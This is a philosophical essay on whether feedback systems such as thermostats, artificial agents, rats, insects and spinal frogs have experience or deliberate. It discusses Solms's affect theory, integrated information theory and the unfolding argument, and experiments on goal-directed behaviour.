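Solms, by contrast, thinks a system must have something to regulate in order to have experience. In *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026) argue that the most basic form of consciousness is affect, meaning feelings such as hunger, pain and suffocation. They think affect evolved from the feedback processes that keep variables such as an organism's temperature and blood gases within safe limits.

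Most bodily regulation is automatic. An overheated mammal sweats or pants, which usually works. But in a burning building the air contains too much carbon dioxide, and breathing normally no longer helps. Most animals that could only follow their reflexes would die there, while an animal that could register whether it was getting closer to safety would have a chance to try something else in time. Solms and colleagues hold that animals register this by feeling it.

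They add that the animal must treat its different needs as different in kind. Suppose it scores 8 out of 10 for overheating and 8 out of 10 for suffocation. If it cared only about the total of 16, it could move away from the flames into thicker smoke, reduce the total to 10, and suffocate. It must also decide which need to deal with first, just as a lecturer may not notice a full bladder until the lecture is over.

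The team has built these features into a computer program. Its agent lives in a simple virtual world and has three needs that it must meet to stay "alive". Another part of the program tracks the true state of the agent's simulated body and surroundings but passes on only limited observations, so the agent has to infer what it needs and can be mistaken. Solms and colleagues call the boundary between the two parts a Markov blanket. The agent prioritizes one need, handles the others with fixed routines, and gains or loses confidence in its plan as it compares results with its expectations. The team suggests that this changing confidence is the physical basis of the agent's feelings.

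### What would count as evidence of feeling

The agent can't talk, so the team looked for a test used on animals. Zebrafish will return to a place where they have been given cocaine, although the drug meets none of their nutritional needs. Many scientists infer that the fish like how it feels. In an informal vote at a 2024 conference in Kathmandu, researchers chose this as the most compelling test of consciousness in a non-human agent.

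Solms and colleagues predict that their agent would pass a similar test. If certain signals had reliably come before the relief of a need, the agent would keep going back to a place that gave it the signals without the relief, until the need grew too strong to miss. But they don't think passing would prove much, since an unfeeling machine might do the same because a faulty sensor registered cocaine as food. They would count the mechanism as evidence if the agent inferred several distinct needs from behind its Markov blanket and uncertainty guided its choices. In their view, an agent with this mechanism could feel something if we merely nudged it away from its preferred state.

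They do not discuss thermostats, but their conditions exclude an ordinary one. It regulates only one quantity, so it has nothing to prioritise. It acts on its reading without estimating how reliable that reading is, so it responds to a lamp beside the sensor as if the whole room were warm. It also doesn't depend on the room being warm.

A ventilation controller is harder to exclude. Suppose it regulates the temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide in an office, estimates all three from unreliable sensors, prioritizes the most urgent, and changes its plan when the results are unexpected. Few of us would think that it feels discomfort when the air is stuffy. Solms, like Jonas, who based purpose on felt need, could reply that the controller has nothing at stake. But the agent's body is also just something outside its Markov blanket, as the office is for the controller. We could make the controller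 shut down permanently if the air got too bad, and I find it hard to believe that this would give it feelings.

Solms and colleagues argue that feeling follows automatically from the features they describe, because a state with those features is subjective and has a distinctive quality. They first take "subjective" to mean that something can be bad for one organism without being bad for the universe, but drought can be bad for an oak tree in the same sense. They compare the difference in quality between two needs to the difference between weight and height. Weight and height differ in kind, but nothing has to feel that difference. They later base subjectivity on the agent's having to infer its own condition, but the ventilation controller has to infer the condition of the office in much the same way. They also say in a footnote that the agent does not represent its own uncertainty, so calling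 this uncertainty "felt" assumes what they need to show.

According to Solms and colleagues, Thomas Nagel, who imagined robots that behave like people but experience nothing, now accepts that an "affective zombie" is logically impossible. But if affect is by definition felt, we still have to find out whether the agent has affect or only something that has the same function.

### Integrated information

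In his theory, Tononi starts from experience and asks what a physical system would need in order to have it. Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014), in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, point out that seeing the word "SONO" on a page is not the same as seeing "SO" on one half-page plus "NO" on another. Experience is unified, and they infer that whatever produces it must be unified too.

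They measure this unity with a quantity called Φ (phi). To calculate it, they first work out how much one can infer about the past and future states of a set of parts from its present state. They then divide the parts into two groups, replace the signals from one group to the other with noise, and work out how much less one can infer. Φ is the smallest change that any such division and direction produces. If signals run only from group A to group B, replacing the signals from B to A changes nothing, because there are none, so Φ is zero. A system can therefore have a positive Φ only if its parts influence each other in both directions.

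Their simplest conscious system is a light detector with two parts, D and P. D receives two signals from outside and one from P, each with a strength of 1, and turns on when the total is at least 2. When D turns on, it turns on P at the next step. P's signal then makes D more sensitive, so that one signal from outside is enough to turn it on. The device has a Φ of 1 and is, according to Oizumi and colleagues, minimally conscious. (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, have since published a new version of the theory, so the exact figure may have changed.)

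If D instead switches on an output that sends nothing back, Φ is zero. An observer might see no difference between such a device and a conscious one.

The conscious detector does not experience light, because its two parts carry information only about each other. A temperature sensor wired the same way would have exactly the same experience, which Oizumi and colleagues describe as roughly "it is like this rather than not like this". The device's feedback also differs from the negative feedback in a thermostat, because P reinforces D's response to light and there is no set point or error to correct.

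*Towards a Generalized Theory of Observers* (Elshatlawy, Rickles et al., 2025) suggests that, under the theory, a thermostat could have extremely rudimentary consciousness because it integrates information about the temperature and responds to it. But the thermostat defined in the paper turns on whenever it registers cold and off whenever it registers heat. Its state depends only on its input, as D's does in the unconscious detector, so it should score zero.

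McCarthy's thermostat is a better candidate, because what it does at 20 degrees depends on its current state. If its memory consists of two parts that keep each other in the same state, the thermostat might have a positive Φ. The larger loop through the heater and the room doesn't give the thermostat a positive Φ, because the room isn't part of the thermostat. We could try to calculate Φ for the room, heater and thermostat together, but if the result were positive, the experience would belong to the combined system.

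### Two machines with the same pattern of states

*Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (Hanson and Walker, 2019) gives a small example of two machines that do the same thing but have different scores. Each machine has two parts, which can be 0 or 1. In the first machine, one part is an AND gate, which becomes 1 if both parts were 1, and the other is an OR gate, which becomes 1 if either was. The second machine replaces the AND gate with a COPY gate, which keeps its previous value.

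| Present state | Next state, AND and OR | Next state, COPY and OR |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 01 | 01 | 01 |
| 10 | 01 | 11 |
| 11 | 11 | 11 |

In both machines, three states stay as they are and the fourth changes into one of them. If we swap the names 01 and 11 in the second machine, it behaves exactly like the first. If we connected a bell to each machine, set to ring in state 01 of the first and state 11 of the second, and started both in state 10, the bells would ring together.

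In the first machine, each gate depends on the other, and Hanson and Walker report that Φ is positive. In the second, the OR gate depends on the COPY gate but not the other way round. Blocking influence from the OR gate to the COPY gate therefore changes nothing, so Φ is zero. According to the theory, only the first machine has any experience.

The second machine is no larger than the first, so the difference in Φ doesn't reflect a difference in efficiency. Usually the machine without feedback has to be bigger. Oizumi and colleagues describe a network with feedback and a feed-forward network, in which signals run only one way. The two give the same responses for at least four steps, but the feed-forward network needs many more parts because it has to pass each earlier state along a chain to remember it.

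The theory therefore supports the claim that some very simple loops have experience, but it undermines the usual argument for that claim. Under the theory, a machine whose signals run only one way could respond to the cold exactly as a person does and have no experience. But the theory doesn't require any particular material, so a silicon brain whose parts affected each other just as neurons do should have the same score as the original.

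### The unfolding argument

Critics have used these duplicates to argue against the theory. In *The unfolding argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) conclude that any theory that identifies consciousness with a causal structure, such as feedback, is "either false or outside the realm of science".

1. Scientists test theories of consciousness against what people report and do.
2. For any system with feedback, there could be a feed-forward system with the same input-output behaviour.
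3. The two systems would give the same reports in every experiment.
4. The theory implies that only the one with feedback is conscious.
5. If the reports are good evidence, the theory is wrong about the feed-forward system. If they are not, we have no way to test the theory.

One reply is that scientists can look inside the system. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a network of four noisy units, which has an integrated information of 0.28 bits, with a feed-forward chain that has none. Their outputs have exactly the same probabilities at the moment of response, so recording only inputs and outputs could not distinguish them, however many trials were run. Recording one internal unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four units does so after about four trials.

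We can find out which system has feedback, but that doesn't tell us whether feedback makes the difference to experience. In people, integration seems to break down when consciousness does. Oizumi and colleagues cite experiments that stimulated the brain magnetically, recorded its response and found this breakdown in deep sleep, under anaesthesia and after brain damage. But the brain's abilities also change in these cases, so either change could explain the loss of consciousness. To separate the two explanations, we would need a system that lost its feedback but kept its abilities, and we couldn't treat its reports as evidence of experience without assuming that the theory is false.

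Defenders also object to the first step. SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020) summarises their reply that the argument assumes a behaviourist or functionalist view of consciousness. They think it is fair to give extra weight to what we know about the inside of a human being. This is reasonable when we compare a person with an unfamiliar machine, but it doesn't show which features of the brain are responsible for experience.

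*First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* (Herzog, Schurger and Doerig, 2022) replies that integrated information theory undermines itself. If experience makes no difference to behaviour, we can't trust what people say about their experiences, yet the theory's axioms rely on such reports. For example, a feed-forward duplicate of Tononi would have no experience according to the theory, but it would write the same papers about the unity of its experience.

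This seems too strong. Feedback may cause Tononi's reports even if a different mechanism could have caused the same ones, just as a match can start a fire that lightning could also have started. His duplicate would be wrong about its own experience, but that doesn't make Tononi wrong about his. The theory is still difficult to test, because nothing either of them says could show which of them is right.

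Hanson and Walker also argue that if two machines with different values of Φ can perform the same computation, natural selection can't favour a high Φ for what the machine computes. Oizumi and colleagues had suggested that evolution would favour integrated brains because they need fewer parts and less wiring. Hanson and Walker use small machines to show that this isn't always true, but they accept that some computations need feedback unless the machine is made larger. So brains may well have evolved a high Φ as a side effect of saving parts and wiring.

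### Too many conscious systems

In *Notes on consciousness. (VIII) Is a thermostat conscious?*, Brette objects that Chalmers's view and Tononi's integrated information theory both attribute consciousness to virtually everything. The objection is fair to Chalmers if his view covers all information, but less fair to Tononi, because his theory implies that even a very complicated feed-forward system has no experience.

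In an exchange in The New York Review of Books, Searle criticised Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch for holding that even a photodiode is not completely unconscious. He added that a system without consciousness contains information only because a conscious observer attributes it to the system. This second point would be a good objection to a theory about messages that someone has to read, but Φ measures how the parts of a system constrain each other's states, and D would affect P in the same way even if nobody interpreted it.

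The theory has stranger implications than a conscious photodiode. In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that simple networks of logic gates can have a very large Φ if they are connected in the right way. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, he reports that Tononi accepted this and agreed that even a flat square grid of XOR gates, each of which compares its inputs, would be conscious. The grid's Φ is roughly proportional to the square root of the number of gates, so a grid with a million times as many gates has about a thousand times the Φ. If a human brain's Φ is finite, a large enough grid would exceed it and, according to the theory, be more conscious than any person.

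Pruss (2024), in *A bit more fun with Integrated Information Theory*, notes that the result holds even when every gate in the grid is at 0 and nothing is changing. Oizumi and colleagues accept this sort of consequence, because on their theory experience depends on how the parts could affect each other. They suggest that some meditators may come close to such a state, with a nearly silent brain and awareness without content.

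It is hard to know how much weight to give the intuition that an idle grid can't be conscious. We have no evidence about the experience of grids, and people's intuitions about unfamiliar systems may be unreliable. But we also have little evidence for the theory outside brains. Its best support comes from comparing waking brains with sleeping, anaesthetised or damaged ones, and other theories can explain much of this evidence. A formula that fits those cases might still be wrong about a grid or a two-part light detector. I think the grid is a good reason to doubt the formula, but it doesn't refute it.

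The theories also disagree about which simple machines could have experience. Solms's conditions exclude the two-part light detector because it has no needs. Tononi's theory might exclude Solms's agent, which is a program, because the theory applies to the physical computer, and an ordinary computer's circuits need not have the same causal structure as the program they run. Of the three, only Chalmers's unrestricted view allows that a thermometer could have experience.

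The assessment framework of Chandaria and colleagues gives thermostats a probability of consciousness of 0.000. They list 37 indicators of consciousness and generously allow the thermostat two, appropriate scaling of its responses and a kind of homeostatic regulation. The result is the same whether they give most weight to behaviour and computation or to the organism and its environment. However, a thermostat whose memory had two interacting parts might also qualify for information integration and recursivity. The part of the list containing those indicators also includes a self-model and metacognition, which Tononi's theory doesn't require.

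## The difference between correcting errors and deliberating

A thermostat turns on the heat without considering alternatives. A person who feels cold may think about lighting the stove, putting on a jumper or going to bed, imagine how each would turn out, and pick one. To see how much this difference matters, we can add abilities to a feedback loop one at a time and ask what each changes and whether it requires experience.

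The simplest feedback loops react only to the present error. In *On being Simple Minded*, Carruthers describes caterpillars that climb trees by heading for the light. When more light enters one eye, the legs on that side move more slowly, which turns the caterpillar towards the light. The difference in light between the eyes is the error signal, and its set point is zero. If someone puts lamps at the bottom of the trees, the caterpillars climb down and starve. A caterpillar blinded in one eye walks in circles, because turning can no longer remove the error.

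### Acting on a forecast

Predictive behaviour was the most advanced class in the 1943 classification, but a heater needs very little to qualify. Suppose that the dial is at 20 degrees, the room is at 20.5 and cooling by 2 degrees an hour, and the radiators take half an hour to warm up. A predictive heater calculates

forecast = 20.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 19.5

and turns on the heat now, because the forecast is half a degree too low. The forecast replaces the reading in the subtraction, and the rest of the loop stays the same.

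The heater forecasts a temperature that the room has not reached, and may never reach if the heater turns on in time. But it forecasts only what will happen if the heat stays off. It doesn't predict the effect of its own heating, so it has no second outcome to compare with the first.

Animals also act early, as when they flee a fire before it burns them. Yin (2013), in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, warns against inferring too quickly that their brains predict the future. An animal that has learned to keep away from smoke could escape many fires by reacting to the smoke it smells now.

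### Several goals at once

A system with several goals can act on whichever error is largest. Its feedback loops can also form a hierarchy. In Yin's account of the nervous system, a higher loop changes the set point of a lower one, and the lower loop then acts to reach it.

We can do the same with the proportional heater, whose output was 1.35 with the outside at 5 degrees and the set point at 20. Suppose we add a loop that lowers the set point whenever the output is above 1.17. At a set point of r, the output settles at 0.09r − 0.45, so the new loop stops lowering the set point at r = 18, and the room settles at 16.7 degrees. The room is cooler and the heater uses less fuel, a trade a household might also make. But the system never represented the two options, a warmer room that uses more fuel and a cooler one that uses less.

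A system with many loops raises the question of whether the whole system or only a part of it is responsible for a movement. In 1978, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt tried to distinguish what an agent does from what merely happens to it. He called a movement purposive if it adjusts to compensate for interference. As Carter explains, the pupil's widening in dim light is purposive by this standard but is not an action, because the person does not guide it. Frankfurt also described a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver may be satisfied with its course and never touch the controls, but he is still guiding the car because he is ready to intervene.

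Frankfurt thought spiders guide their movements too. A spider acts when it walks across its web, but not when we pick it up and move it. *Mind and Reality Lecture 11* reconstructs his argument as follows.

1. Spiders' lives contain a contrast between acting and being moved.
2. Human lives contain the same contrast.
3. Spiders have no intentions and do not deliberate.
4. So intention does not explain the contrast in spiders.
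5. So it does not explain the contrast in people either.

The lecture suggests questioning the second premise, since a person's actions might differ from mere movements in some further way. The third premise is also open to doubt. To reach prey it can't leap to, Portia, a jumping spider that hunts other spiders, will climb down from its perch, cross the floor and climb a different pole, which looks a lot like planning.

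But if the argument works, a creature can act without deliberating. *questions about intentional action* (2009) points out that whether spiders act intentionally depends on what we want a theory of intentional action to explain. Spiders act intentionally if the theory is meant to explain guided movement, but not if it is meant to explain what an agent does self-consciously and deliberately.

Frankfurt left it unclear what makes guidance the agent's own. Buehler, in *Guidance of Visual Attention*, looks for the answer in psychology. A macaque searching bushes for raspberries directs its attention from place to place, until a bright object at the edge of its vision captures its attention. Buehler argues that in primates a central system controls the directed shifts but not the capture. This system switches between tasks, keeps relevant information in memory and suppresses distractions. He conjectures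 that other animals guide their acts through some central structure, not necessarily a psychological one, that coordinates their parts. If he is right, guidance probably comes in degrees, as coordination does. The heater with a fuel limit has a little of this coordination, while an ordinary thermostat has no separate capacities to coordinate.

### What counts as a choice

McCarthy defined a machine's output as a deliberate action if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. To make sense of this, he needed a theory that lets us change one quantity and hold the others fixed. For example, if u = f(x, y, z), with f(1, 1, 1) = 3 and f(2, 1, 1) = 5, then when x, y and z are all 1, it is true within the theory that u would be 5 if x were 2, although in the world changing x might also have changed y.

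He compared this with two ski instructors who disagree about whether a pupil fell because he didn't bend his knees or because he put his weight on the wrong ski. They can settle it by watching a film, because they share a theory of skiing. They don't have to imagine a whole world in which the pupil skied better.

A thermostat meets McCarthy's definition if its set point counts as an intention, since turning the dial down far enough would turn off the heat. The definition excludes a furnace that comes on because of a short circuit, since the dial has no effect on that. So it separates what a system does on purpose from what happens by accident, but it doesn't require the system to deliberate.

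Under McCarthy's definition, a free action must result from a belief of the form "I should do X now", and changing this belief to "I shouldn't do X now" must prevent the action. The thermostat's three beliefs are all about the room, so none of its switching is free. McCarthy also described a program that deliberates by finding its options, examining their consequences and deciding which is best.

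When a valve stuck in his own heating system and the upstairs overheated, the household turned everything off until the house had cooled, then let both floors warm up together. The system was physically able to do this, but its thermostat did not represent it as an option.

List sets three conditions for free choice: the system must be an intentional agent, have alternative courses of action, and have intentional states that make the difference to what it does. List argues that a deterministic machine can meet the second condition even though its exact state allows only one next step, because what matters is what is possible given its state as described at the level of agency. For example, a woman's beliefs and desires may leave open whether she lights the stove or fetches a jumper, even if the exact state of her brain does not.

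This reply needs a restriction, because we can always create alternatives by leaving details out of a description. If we know only that the room is at 20 degrees, an on-off thermostat may be heating or idle. List avoids attributing a choice to the thermostat by using only the descriptions that best explain a system, and the best description of a thermostat includes its present state. But his conditions don't require deliberation, since he allows an agent to evaluate its options in any way from "slow and deliberative to fast and instinctive". We therefore need other evidence that a system represents outcomes before it acts.

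### The rat and the lever

In 1981 the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported such evidence from rats. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for food. They then fed some of the rats the same food away from the lever and injected them with lithium chloride, which made them ill. After several pairings, these rats ate much less of the food. The other rats received the same food and injections, but at separate times, so they did not come to dislike the food. Finally, all the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered anything.

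The rats that had learned to dislike the food pressed the lever less. They had never fallen ill after pressing it, so the illness could not have directly discouraged pressing. The natural explanation is that they had learned separately that pressing produces this food and that this food is bad, and then combined the two.

The test has to take place without food. If the lever still delivered pellets, the rats would find out that pressing now led to something nasty, and this alone could discourage them. Both groups press less when no food comes, so the experimenters compare the groups with each other.

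Adams reported in 1982 that the result depends on how much training the rats have had. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less after the food was paired with illness. Rats that had made 500 rewarded presses also came to dislike the food, but they pressed about as much as rats that still liked it. Psychologists call this a habit, in which the sight of the lever triggers the press without any representation of its outcome.

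Even small differences between outcomes can affect what rats do. In later experiments, thirsty rats learned several responses that produced liquids differing only in a minor flavour. Pairing a flavour with illness reduced the responses that had produced it, while pairing it with sugar increased those responses.

### Stored values and predicted outcomes

Computer scientists draw a parallel distinction between two ways of learning from reward. A model-free learner stores a single value for each action and adjusts it after each attempt:

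V ← V + α(R − V)

Here V is the stored value, R is the value of what the action just produced, and α sets how quickly the learner adjusts. A model-based learner stores each action's outcome and how good that outcome is, and works out the action's value when it has to choose.

Suppose half of all presses produce a pellet, and a pellet is worth 1 until illness makes it worth 0. With α = 0.1, the two learners value pressing as follows.

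| | Before the illness | After the illness | After ten unrewarded presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Model-based | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 0 = 0 | 0 |

The model-free learner behaves like the rats with 500 presses, and the model-based learner like those with 100. The model-free learner is also a kind of error-corrector, since it learns by reducing R − V, the gap between what it received and what it expected. But it has to press to learn that pressing has become worthless.

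An animal could pass the illness test without imagining the outcome at the moment of choice. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) describes an intermediate method, the successor representation, which stores predictions of the situations that will follow. A rat using it would remember that pressing tends to lead to food, combine this with the food's new value, and stop pressing. Blocking a corridor in a maze would reveal the difference. This rat would keep predicting that a left turn leads to food until it relearned the route, while a rat that worked through the route in its head would see the problem as soon as it knew about the block.

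Brain recordings give more direct evidence that rats look ahead. At a fork in a maze, a rat often pauses and faces each path in turn. In 2007 Adam Johnson and David Redish recorded from the hippocampus, a part of the brain that tracks location, as rats reached such forks. The location represented by the cells briefly moved ahead of the rat, sometimes along one path and then the other.

This is much closer to deliberation than anything in a thermostat. But Sion warns that a signal about a possible future may not affect the choice, and that failing to find such a signal proves little. He tried to decode from a language model's internal activity which of two unchosen routes would continue. His decoder was right 52.1% of the time, against 50% for guessing, but he does not conclude that the model represented no alternatives.

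### Criteria for belief and desire

Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, defend a test for animal belief and desire that they had proposed five years earlier. Under this test, an action should be explained by beliefs and desires only if experiments show that it depends on both a belief that the action will cause an outcome and a desire for that outcome. Experimenters test for the desire by changing the outcome's value, as Adams and Dickinson did, and for the belief by changing whether the action causes the outcome.

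One way to do this is to give away free food. The causal effect of pressing is

P(food | press) − P(food | no press)

If a press produces food 30% of the time and nothing else does, the difference between the probability of food with a press and without one is 0.3. If food also arrives 30% of the time without a press, the difference is zero, although presses are followed by food as often as before. Rats press less as the difference shrinks. Carruthers adds that rats and humans share an illusion. If a sound accompanies the free food, both keep acting as if their own actions were producing the rewards.

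Pigeons can fail the belief test. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that had learned that a small visual stimulus signals food, and so pecked at it. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever it pecked. The pigeon eventually stopped, and food followed the stimulus again, which made it start pecking again. It went through two full cycles in 40 trials. The pigeon does better than the thermostat wired to a cooling unit, which never stops, but a bird that believed its pecking prevented the food would not have started again.

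The test can also miss beliefs and desires. Thirsty rats work harder than hungry ones for sugar water only after they have drunk it while thirsty, because they have to learn how good it is in that state. An experimenter who didn't know this could wrongly conclude that their pressing was a habit.

Passing the test doesn't settle how the rat's mind works either. In *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour*, de Wit and Dickinson (2009) argue that associations can account for this sort of decision-making. The thought of a goal might call to mind the action that once achieved it, or the thought of an action might call to mind its outcome. For a functionalist, a belief could consist of such associations, so this account explains how a rat could have a belief about the lever and need not imply that it has none. Other researchers use broader tests. According to Neuroscience News' *What it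 means when animals have beliefs*, Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak propose four criteria, including flexible use of information, and find that beliefs cause some behaviour in rats, chimpanzees and dogs.

### Whether insects have beliefs

Carruthers thinks that Heyes and Dickinson require too much, and that ants and bees have minds. On his account, an animal has a mind only if it has distinct belief states and desire states that interact in ways that depend on their contents. An animal doesn't qualify just because it is useful to describe it as having beliefs and desires, or because perception guides a fixed routine, as when a butterfly lands on a leaf to lay her eggs.

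His main objection is that much animal behaviour is neither habit nor reasoning about causes. A Tunisian desert ant keeps track of its position by combining the direction and distance of each stretch of its journey. An ant that has gone 40 metres east and 30 metres north can head straight for its nest, 50 metres away, over ground it has never crossed. It can't have formed a habit of walking that route, and it doesn't have to think that walking in a certain direction will cause it to arrive. It needs only a goal and a representation of where the goal is. Butterfill, in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, likewise concludes that there are at least two kinds of purposive action, because neither of the usual models fits every case.

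I think Carruthers is right that a belief about how to reach a goal can be about places instead of causes. But the ant's journey home is weak evidence of belief and desire. The ant's record of its distance and direction from the nest works like an error signal, and the ant walks until the recorded distance reaches zero. If someone picks up a homing ant and sets it down elsewhere, it heads for where the nest would be if it hadn't been moved. It misrepresents its position, much as a thermostat beside a lamp misrepresents the room's temperature.

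The case is stronger when an animal can use the same stored information for different goals. Carruthers describes rats that found food in both a dark room and a white room of a maze. The next day they received a shock in a different dark room and food in a different white one. Back in the maze, they went straight to the white room. A honeybee that has found flowers can fly back to them or dance in the hive to direct other bees there. In *Invertebrate Minds*, Carruthers extends the claim to planning by spiders and navigating insects.

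Heyes and Dickinson would ask how we know that a bee's map means anything to the bee. Evolution can make a mindless routine look sensible in an animal's normal surroundings, so they want to see what the animal does when its actions no longer have their usual effects. This request is reasonable, but researchers could meet it by changing where things are instead of what the bee's actions cause.

Calvo Garzón objects in *On the Cognitive Architecture of Insects and Other Information-Processing Systems* that if ants and bees have minds by Carruthers's standard, plants do too. Carruthers could accept that plants have minds if they combined separately stored information with separate goals. But a plant that only responds to light and water in fixed ways fails his test, as does the butterfly's egg-laying routine.

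None of this shows that a bee feels anything. In 2000 Carruthers defended a higher-order theory of consciousness, on which bees would presumably not be conscious. On the rival theories of Fred Dretske and Michael Tye, a creature is conscious if certain perceptual information is available to it for forming beliefs and making decisions, so a bee with beliefs and desires probably is conscious. *Insects and the Problem of Simple Minds* asks whether bees are "natural zombies", and the two kinds of theory suggest opposite answers even if everyone agrees about what bees believe.

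### Evaluating one's own goals

The rat stops wanting the pellets after they make it ill, and the heater's second loop lowers its set point to save fuel. Both change a goal, but neither evaluates whether the goal is worth having. Frankfurt thought the ability to evaluate one's own goals separates persons from other creatures with minds. As Greenspan explains his terms, a person's will is the desire that actually moves her, and a volition is a desire "meant" to do so. A smoker who wants a cigarette, but wants her desire to quit to win, has a volition even on days when she smokes. Frankfurt called a creature without volitions a "wanton". According to *Harry Frankfurt*, wantons follow their desires but do not care which of them takes effect.

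To evaluate a goal in this sense, a system has to represent the goal as its own and consider not having it. McCarthy described four levels of self-awareness. The simplest involves little more than constantly observing or controlling some quantities, such as the positions of one's limbs. The most advanced requires beliefs about the past and about what one believes, wants and can do, as well as the ability to imagine future situations. He thought introspection should in principle be easier for programs than for people, because a program can inspect its entire memory. An operating system that regularly checks itself for corruption already does this in a small way, and nobody supposes it must feel something to do so.

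### Whether deliberation must be conscious

"Deliberate", like "want" and "aware", can refer either to a process or to what it is like to go through it. People usually think of deliberation as consciously going over the options, so someone might say that a system which compares outcomes without experience only computes an answer. This may be true if "deliberate" refers to the experience. The substantive question is whether a system could compare outcomes, and choose because of the comparison, without experience.

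The thirsty rats suggest a reason to think it couldn't. They had to drink the sugar water while thirsty before its new value affected their lever pressing. Similarly, rats made ill by a food may need to taste it again before they avoid the lever that produces it. Perhaps they are finding out how the food now makes them feel, and without feelings they couldn't value outcomes. People, too, often discover what they want by trying something and noticing how it makes them feel.

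This is a plausible account of how rats and people assign values, but it doesn't show that this is the only way to assign them. A robot could measure how its body responds to a substance, store the result and use it in later choices. It would have to sample the substance again after its needs changed, so it would produce the same pattern as the rats. Saying that only a felt response would count as a value assumes the conclusion.

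List separates the capacity for choice from consciousness, as his zombie example showed. Sion similarly separates representing future outcomes from consciousness, and adds that a rat's pause at a fork is not a record of conscious thought. I think they are right about the capacity to deliberate. It consists of representations of actions and outcomes, values, and a comparison that affects what the system does, and we can specify all of these without mentioning experience.

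Whether systems that can deliberate have experience depends on which theory of consciousness is true, and few theories make deliberation the threshold. A system can meet the conditions that Solms and colleagues set without comparing imagined actions. Higher-order theories set a higher threshold, awareness of one's own mental states, which a system would also need to evaluate its goals.

### Differences of kind and degree

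Prediction and multiple goals make a feedback system better at correcting errors. The predictive heater still subtracts one number from another, and a hierarchy of loops is still made up of feedback loops. These systems differ from simpler ones in degree, even when their behaviour is as flexible as a spider's.

A system that represents alternative actions and their outcomes differs in kind from one that only corrects errors. It has states about actions it may never take and outcomes that may never happen, and these states affect what it does now. It can therefore give up an action without first trying it and failing, which a thermostat or an animal acting from habit cannot do. Systems that represent alternatives vary greatly in how many options they consider and how far ahead they look. A rat that stops pressing one lever has shown that it represents an outcome, but not that it has compared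 several. Choosing between two levers according to which food made it ill is better evidence of comparison, and so is neural activity that represents paths down both arms of a maze.

To evaluate its own goals, a system must represent its own desires, but this doesn't obviously require a new process. The smoker can compare a future in which she still wants cigarettes with one in which she doesn't, much as she would compare two jobs. A rat that represents pellets and levers may be unable to represent its own wanting at all, so the two may differ in what they can think about as well as in how many options they consider. We can't infer from that difference alone whether the rat feels anything.

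## Goal-directed movement without awareness in humans and animals

Unlike rats, people can report what they notice, and their bodies contain many feedback loops. If some of these loops correct errors that the person doesn't notice, then feedback control can occur without an experience that the person can report. Physiologists were arguing about a feedback loop in the frog's spinal cord long before psychologists tested this in people.

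### The frog that changes feet

In 1853 the German physiologist Eduard Pflüger published experiments on decapitated frogs. *The Curious Case of the Decapitated Frog* (Klein, 2016) describes the version later taught in textbooks. The experimenter destroys the frog's brain, hangs the frog from a hook and touches its thigh with paper dipped in acetic acid. The frog wipes the acid away with one foot. The experimenter then washes the frog, waits five minutes, cuts off that foot and applies the acid again. The frog typically wipes with the other foot or rubs its thigh against a nearby surface.

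Earlier physiologists had treated the first wipe as a reflex, a movement that follows mechanically from a stimulus. Pflüger thought that changing feet was a choice of means to an end, and took it as evidence that the spinal cord has its own consciousness. T. H. Huxley, in *Has a Frog a Soul* (1870), quotes him as accepting that a kitten with a cut spinal cord has two souls, one on each side of the cut.

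The philosopher Rudolf Lotze replied that the frog's nervous system had learned these movements before it lost its brain, so they no longer needed consciousness to guide them. But headless frogs also cope with positions they are unlikely to have been in before. If an experimenter holds the irritated leg at a right angle to the body, the other leg slowly rises to the same position and rubs off the acid. Huxley agreed that the spinal cord had solved a new problem.

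A feedback loop could explain this without either a stored habit for every position or a choice. The loop keeps producing movement as long as the irritation lasts, so if one leg fails to end the irritation, the other could start moving. This fits a detail in Huxley's *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (1874). When someone holds the nearer leg still, the frog uses the other one only "by and by". A heating system that starts a second heater if the room is still cold after ten minutes also changes its means without comparing them. The raised leg is harder to explain, because the cord must use information about where the irritated leg is, but a torpedo also uses information about where the ship is. Nobody has shown that the headless frog represents an outcome before acting, as the rats did when they stopped pressing for food that had made them ill.

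A frog needs more than its spinal cord for some actions. It needs at least the back of its brain to swim, and a frog that has lost only the front of its brain will jump around a book placed between it and the light. However, William Rutherford reported in 1871 that a frog switches feet in Pflüger's experiment even when its spinal cord is disconnected from its brain. The spinal frog is therefore a real example of an isolated feedback system in an animal.

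### What an injured man can report

Huxley's 1874 address compares the frog with a man whose spinal cord was severed in an accident. If someone tickles the soles of the man's feet, his legs draw up vigorously, but he feels nothing. Huxley concluded that the cord below the injury is not conscious, and that a frog's cord probably isn't either. He thought even an intact, reasoning frog could not act more purposively than the spinal frog, yet he called the spinal frog "a mere insensible machine".

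Huxley also saw the weakness in this argument. The man's words come from his brain, so they show only that no feeling from his legs reaches it. If someone insists that the lower cord has its own consciousness but can't communicate it, Huxley admitted, "there is no means of driving him from his position by logic". He relied instead on a legal maxim that treats what does not appear in the same way as what does not exist. The maxim is a sensible rule for deciding what to believe without evidence, but it provides no evidence that the lower cord lacks consciousness.

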